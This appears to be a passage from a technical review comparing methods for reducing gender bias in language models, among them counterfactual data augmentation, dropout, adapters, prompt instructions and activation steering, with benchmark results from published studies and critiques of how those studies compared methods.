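People can try to reduce a model's bias without first locating it, by retraining the model on balanced text, training a small add-on, or writing an instruction into the prompt. A targeted fix is worth the extra work only if it works better than these methods.

### How swapping the training data works

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes how often words occur together. Suppose that in sentences about a nurse, "she" follows a certain phrase 90 times in the training text and "he" 10 times. A model that predicts the next word does best if its probabilities match these frequencies. After CDA adds a swapped copy of every sentence, each pronoun occurs 90 + 10 = 100 times. In general, if the counts are *n*_she and *n*_he, the best probability for "she", leaving other words aside, becomes

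(*n*_she + *n*_he) / [2(*n*_she + *n*_he)] = 1/2

The swap also changes "actress", because the word itself is gendered. "The actress said that she" becomes "The actor said that he", so "she" still follows "actress" every time. In principle, CDA can therefore weaken a stereotype and leave factual gender alone, which DAMA's projection could not do. But CDA depends on the list of words to swap. If "landlady" is missing from the list, the new text will contain "The landlady said that he". Swapping can also produce false sentences, such as one about a man giving birth. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a context-aware form of CDA.

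The method can also cover more than two groups. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) reassign all the groups in a sentence together, so two different groups never become the same group. With male, female and neutral words, a sentence about a woman has two alternatives, and a sentence about a woman and a man has five. They used this for race and religion, but their gender list has only male and female words.

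Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried two versions of CDA in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. In the one-sided version, the model continues training on only the swapped sentences. In the example above, that text would have "he" 90 times and "she" 10 times, so a model that learned it perfectly would have the opposite stereotype. One-sided training did sometimes reverse the link between gender and profession. The two-sided version uses both the original and the swapped sentences. The researchers trained BERT on these from scratch, which took 36 hours on a large group of Google's processors.

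### Retraining with more dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero during training. For a value *h* and a dropout rate *p*, the model uses

*h̃* = 0 with probability *p*, and *h* / (1 − *p*) otherwise

The average of *h̃* is still *h*, but the model can't depend on any single value being present. If an attention head usually links "she" to "nurse", dropout sometimes breaks that link, and the model has to predict the word without it. Webster and colleagues therefore expected more dropout to weaken stereotypes. They raised BERT's dropout rate from 10% to 15% for attention weights and 20% for hidden activations, then continued training on Wikipedia for three and a half hours.

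Dropout needs no word list, but it can't target only stereotypes. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) warns that dropout may also stop a model from learning desirable associations.

The table gives the results for the large version of BERT. The first two rows show how strongly the model's lean towards women in each profession correlates with the actual proportion of women in it. The third is for recognizing people's professions from their biographies, and shows how steeply the model's advantage on women's biographies over men's rises with the proportion of women in the profession. The next two give the average number of completions per template, such as "Maria studied ___ at college", that are significantly more common for one gender. All five would be zero in an unbiased model.

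| Measure | Original | More dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Completions after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Completions after names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Coreference accuracy (F1) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Both methods clearly reduced bias in coreference and sentence similarity, but neither helped with the biographies. Dropout lowered coreference accuracy by five points, which supports the warning about desirable associations. CDA barely lowered accuracy, but it had little effect on names, which were not on its list.

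Webster and colleagues tested how well CDA works on names outside its list by replacing only names that begin with A to M. Choosing the gender of each replacement at random worked best. The count of gendered completions fell by more than two thirds for these names (from 3.9 to 1.2) but by only a fifth for names beginning with N to Z (from 2.5 to 2.0), a result they call encouraging. LSDM is also weaker on occupations outside its list.

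### Weaker results on other tests

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, had less success with the same two methods. They gave BERT and GPT-2 small extra training on Wikipedia, with either swapped text (CDA) or more dropout. In GPT-2, CDA raised the StereoSet gender score from 62.7 to 64.0, further from the ideal of 50, and left the CrowS-Pairs score unchanged at 56.9. Dropout made both scores slightly worse. Perplexity rose by 17% with CDA and 24% with dropout.

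BERT did a little better. CDA lowered its StereoSet score from 60.3 to 59.6 and its CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 56.1, while dropout improved only CrowS-Pairs. Both methods also lowered BERT's perplexity, probably because of the extra training on Wikipedia. When fine-tuned for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the debiased models performed about as well as the originals.

Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from when the models were trained on balanced text. Webster's CDA model was trained on it from the start, whereas Meade's had already learned the stereotypes. Timing doesn't explain the dropout results, since both groups applied dropout to a finished model. The tests also differ, and StereoSet covers traits as well as professions.

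The most consistent method in the survey was Self-Debias, by Schick and colleagues, which doesn't change the model. It adds a description such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender", checks which next words become more likely, and lowers their probabilities in the real output. This reduced both of GPT-2's bias scores slightly and raised perplexity by only 6%. But it works only when a model generates text, so it can't help a classifier that uses the model's internal vectors.

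### Tracing a model after debiasing

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used causal mediation analysis to inspect debiased models rather than to choose what to edit. They debiased GPT-2 small and BERT with CDA or more dropout, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also fine-tuned debiased and ordinary versions to detect toxic comments. They traced the GPT-2 models as Vig and colleagues did, by replacing a profession with "man" or "woman". The table shows the total effects.

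| GPT-2 small | No debiasing | CDA | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before toxicity training | 2.87 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| After toxicity training | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduced the total effect by 29% and dropout reduced it by 35%, but toxicity fine-tuning alone reduced it by 96%. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may work as an additional debiasing phase.

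That seems unlikely. A total effect of 0.12 means that replacing "engineer" with "woman" makes the ratio of "she" to "he" only 12% larger on average. If "she" were a fifth as likely as "he" after "engineer", it would still be less than a quarter as likely after "woman". Even a model without stereotypes should respond more strongly to "woman" than that. Toxicity training rewards correct labels without rewarding correct pronouns, and it more likely damaged the model's ability to predict pronouns. Jeoung and Diesner do not report perplexity, which could have shown this.

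The smaller reductions from CDA and dropout are also ambiguous, since they could partly reflect a loss of factual gender information. The absolute values are hard to interpret too. Before any debiasing, the average total effect is 3.96 for male-stereotyped professions and 30.2 for female-stereotyped ones, but 2.87 overall, which is lower than both. Vig and colleagues found a total effect of 112.3 in the same model, though they used 17 templates and Jeoung and Diesner used four.

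The neurons with the largest effects were in the first two layers, counting the word embedding, and these layers also showed the largest changes after debiasing and fine-tuning. Jeoung and Diesner conclude that the bias may originate there and recommend that future work focus on them.

But the effect in the lowest layer has to fall whenever the total effect falls, because overwriting the whole embedding is the same as replacing the word. If retraining had changed only the last layer, making it less sensitive to gender, the indirect effects of neurons in the embedding would shrink even though the embedding had not changed. The result therefore shows where the effects were large to begin with, but not where retraining altered the model. A better test would copy one layer at a time from the debiased model into the original and measure how much the bias falls.

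In the CDA model, one of the strongest attention heads was head 10 of layer 5, which Vig and colleagues had found attending to the stereotypical occupation. In "The driver transported the housekeeper to job because she", this head gave about half of its attention to "keeper", but only about a fifth when "he" replaced "she". The head still seems to follow the stereotype after CDA, at least in this sentence.

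The strongest heads were in layer 0 in the original GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after CDA, and in layer 10 after toxicity training. The result for the original model differs from that of Vig and colleagues, who found the strongest heads in layers 4 and 5.

Other tests gave conflicting results. Dropout reduced the total effect more than CDA did, but it raised GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 57.6, while CDA lowered it to 55.0. SEAT measures whether a model's vectors associate male and female names with subjects such as careers and family. The original GPT-2 showed no significant bias on SEAT, but after either method it showed significant bias on three of the six gender tests. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that this is because SEAT uses names while the debiasing concentrated on pronouns. They recommend using more than one measure.

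They also treat a lower CrowS-Pairs score as better, even below 50. BERT scored 42.4 after CDA and toxicity training, about as far from 50 as its original 57.3 but in the opposite direction.

### Training a small part without locating the bias

Researchers can also train a small number of parameters without first tracing the bias to particular components. Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained only the layer norms of GPT-2 small. Each layer norm rescales the running vector and has a learned scale and shift for each of the vector's 768 coordinates. GPT-2 small has 25 layer norms, so they trained 25 × 2 × 768 = 38,400 parameters, or 0.03% of the model.

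The training text was 3,680 sentences from WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, including both sentences of each CrowS-Pairs pair. Training only the selected components lowered the StereoSet gender score from 62.7 to 60.1. A score of 50 indicates no stereotype preference, so about 79% of the excess remained. Training the whole model on the same sentences lowered the score only to 61.5. The language modelling score fell by less than one point in both cases.

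Gira and colleagues conclude that the prejudice StereoSet measures is in a relatively small part of GPT-2. This doesn't follow, because the layer norms throughout the model affect the input to every attention head and MLP, so training a small number of parameters can change the computation everywhere.

Training the position and word embeddings as well raised the gender score to 64.7, which was worse than before any training. Vig and colleagues had found the strongest neuron effects in the word embedding, so a part that carries a lot of gender information is not necessarily a good one to retrain.

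Xie and Lukasiewicz compared three small add-ons, all trained on swapped Wikipedia text while the original weights stayed fixed. An adapter is a small network after each feed-forward layer, which changes the vector *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*hW*_down)*W*_up

In GPT-2 small, *W*_down reduces the 768 coordinates to 16, *f* is a nonlinear function, and *W*_up expands the result back to 768. The adapters have 304,320 parameters in total, about 0.24% of the model. Prefix tuning gives the attention heads in every layer 16 extra trainable vectors to attend to. Prompt tuning adds 16 trainable vectors only at the start of the input, a total of 12,288 parameters.

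The next table combines their results for GPT-2 small with those of Meade and colleagues, whose testing procedure they followed. SentenceDebias, by Liang and colleagues, subtracts gender directions from the model's vectors, somewhat like DAMA.

| Method | Tested by | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 62.7 | 56.9 | – |
| CDA, whole model | Meade and colleagues | 64.0 | 56.9 | 17% |
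| More dropout | Meade and colleagues | 63.4 | 57.6 | 24% |
| Self-Debias | Meade and colleagues | 60.8 | 56.1 | 6% |
| SentenceDebias | Meade and colleagues | 56.1 | 56.1 | 117% |
| CDA, whole model | Xie and Lukasiewicz | 61.9 | 55.9 | 176% |
| CDA, prefix tuning | Xie and Lukasiewicz | 61.4 | 54.7 | 6% |
| CDA, prompt tuning | Xie and Lukasiewicz | 61.3 | 54.1 | 3% |
| CDA, adapters | Xie and Lukasiewicz | 60.3 | 52.3 | 19% |

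Adapters removed two thirds of the excess on CrowS-Pairs but only 18% on StereoSet. They did better in BERT, where they removed 77% on CrowS-Pairs and 41% on StereoSet and slightly lowered perplexity. Training the adapters for GPT-2 took about five hours on one processor, compared with seven for training the whole model. The debiased models kept most of their factual knowledge.

These results cast doubt on targeted retraining. Retraining the heads that Chintam and colleagues located with DiffMask+ removed about 38% of the excess on CrowS-Pairs and raised perplexity by 17%. Adapters removed almost twice as much with a similar rise in perplexity, and prompt tuning removed about 40% with a rise of only 3%. The comparison is rough, since Chintam and colleagues used a revised edition of CrowS-Pairs and much less training text, but it gives no sign that locating the heads first helps.

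Very small training sets may be enough for some purposes. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) explores "few-shot data interventions", which alter only a handful of examples. A fix built from so few examples needs testing on words and sentence forms very different from those in the examples.

### How fair the earlier comparisons were

The table's two rows for whole-model CDA show how much a result can depend on who trains the model. Both groups trained GPT-2 small on swapped Wikipedia text, but perplexity rose by 17% in one case and 176% in the other. Whether a targeted fix that raised perplexity by 20% would seem less harmful than whole-model CDA therefore depends on which of the two results it is compared with.

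Researchers who propose a targeted fix usually build and tune the competing methods themselves, and they have less reason to look hard for good settings for those methods than for their own. Limisiewicz and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Yu and Ananiadou all trained their baselines on template prompts or on a few thousand sentences at most. None of them applied CDA to a large body of natural text, as is usual. The losses of general ability in these experiments may therefore come partly from the narrow training data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

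LSDM had a further advantage, because its equations protect ordinary text and the fine-tuning it competed with had no such protection. A fairer competitor would minimize

loss on balanced text + *λ* · KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model) on ordinary text

where *λ* sets how strongly training protects the model's other predictions. The researchers would then choose *λ* and the learning rate as carefully as the settings of their own method.

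Chintam and colleagues made a better comparison because they trained every version on the same natural, balanced sentences. But they did not include adapters or prompt tuning, and no other study discussed here trains both located components and adapters on the same balanced text.

### Post-training and prompts

Most people now use chat models that have been through post-training, in which developers train a pretrained language model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. Developers can use post-training to discourage biased answers without knowing which components produce them. In an early example, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) reduced biased output from GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on a small curated dataset.

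Post-training mainly targets a model's answers to direct questions, so it may leave bias that appears only indirectly. A chat model might reject the claim that women make worse engineers and still link engineering with men when it writes a story. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites Bai and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that modern models have implicit biases in word associations and simulated decisions. A model's answers to direct questions about stereotypes are therefore a poor guide to its behavior in other tasks.

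A user can also add an instruction such as "do not let gender influence this decision". This takes almost no effort, and earlier studies of hiring decisions found that it worked. Karvonen and Marks tested whether it still works in more realistic conditions.

Researchers gave models real résumés with names that suggest a man or a woman, or a Black or a white applicant, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions to avoid bias. With only the résumé and a simple task, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, both in leading models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini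 2.5 Flash, and in models with public weights.

When a gap appeared, it always favoured women over men and Black over white applicants. A model that simply links skilled jobs with men would be expected to favour men, so reducing that stereotype would not necessarily narrow the hiring gap and could widen it. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it gave neutral-sounding justifications for their decisions.

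### An internal fix without tracing

Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal activations of the models with public weights. Like DAMA, their method finds a direction related to gender, but it sets every activation to a neutral point along that direction rather than removing the direction completely.

For each layer, they average the activations for texts about women and for texts about men. They subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its usual spread, and scale the result to length one to get the direction *u*. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two averages, the neutral point is halfway between them:

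*b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

While the model runs, each activation *v* becomes

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

so that *v*′ · *u* = *b* whatever the text says. For example, if texts about women average 3 along the direction and texts about men average 1, every activation gets the value 2. The choice of the midpoint matters. When the researchers set the value to zero instead, some models, such as Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. De Cao and colleagues had warned that zero is not always neutral, and here that caused serious damage.

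The method reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than 0.5%, and the Gemma-3 models lost between 1% and 3.7%. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, but the test used real résumés and company descriptions, so the evidence that this method generalizes is stronger than for most targeted fixes.

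The researchers changed every layer without using causal tracing to choose among them. Their success shows that an internal fix can work well without localization, though they did not test whether changing only a few layers chosen by tracing would have been enough.

Hiring is also a convenient task for this method, because a fair decision doesn't require the applicant's gender. The same change would probably make a model worse at choosing "she" for an actress, and MMLU would be unlikely to show it.

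### Choosing between the alternatives

The table compares the main options. The costs are for different models, so they give only a rough idea.

| Option | Access needed | Cost | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA on the whole model | Weights and training text | 7 hours on one processor for GPT-2 small; 36 hours on a large group for BERT from scratch | Best for words on the swap list | Perplexity up 17% to 176% in GPT-2 |
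| More dropout | Weights and training text | 3.5 hours on a large group for BERT | Any association, useful or not | Coreference accuracy down 5 points in BERT |
| Small add-ons trained with CDA | Weights and training text | 5 hours on one processor for GPT-2 small | Good on CrowS-Pairs, weaker on StereoSet | Perplexity up 3% to 19% in GPT-2 |
| DAMA or LSDM | Weights | Tracing, then a modest computation | DAMA extends to new occupations; LSDM mostly does not | DAMA removes factual gender too |
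| Post-training | Normally the developer's | High | The kinds of request it covers | Implicit bias may remain |
| Instruction in the prompt | None beyond ordinary use | Almost none | Failed in realistic hiring tasks | Few, but unpredictable results |
| Setting gender to a midpoint | Weights, and control of the running model | No training | All the hiring scenarios tested | MMLU down by up to 3.7%; probably weakens factual gender |

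The choice of method depends largely on access to the model. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't change the model's activations or weights in these ways, so it relies on the developer's post-training and its own prompts. It can still test the model on its own task with all the details of real use, for example by submitting the same résumé under different names.

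For someone who has the model's weights, the choice depends on whether the task needs gender. If it doesn't, as in screening applicants, setting gender to a midpoint has the strongest evidence. If the model has to write about people, training adapters or a prompt on swapped text is a sensible first attempt, because swapped text can preserve the difference between "nurse" and "actress". Nobody has yet shown that it does with the stereotype and factual coefficients that Limisiewicz and colleagues used for DAMA, but running their test on an adapter would take little extra work.
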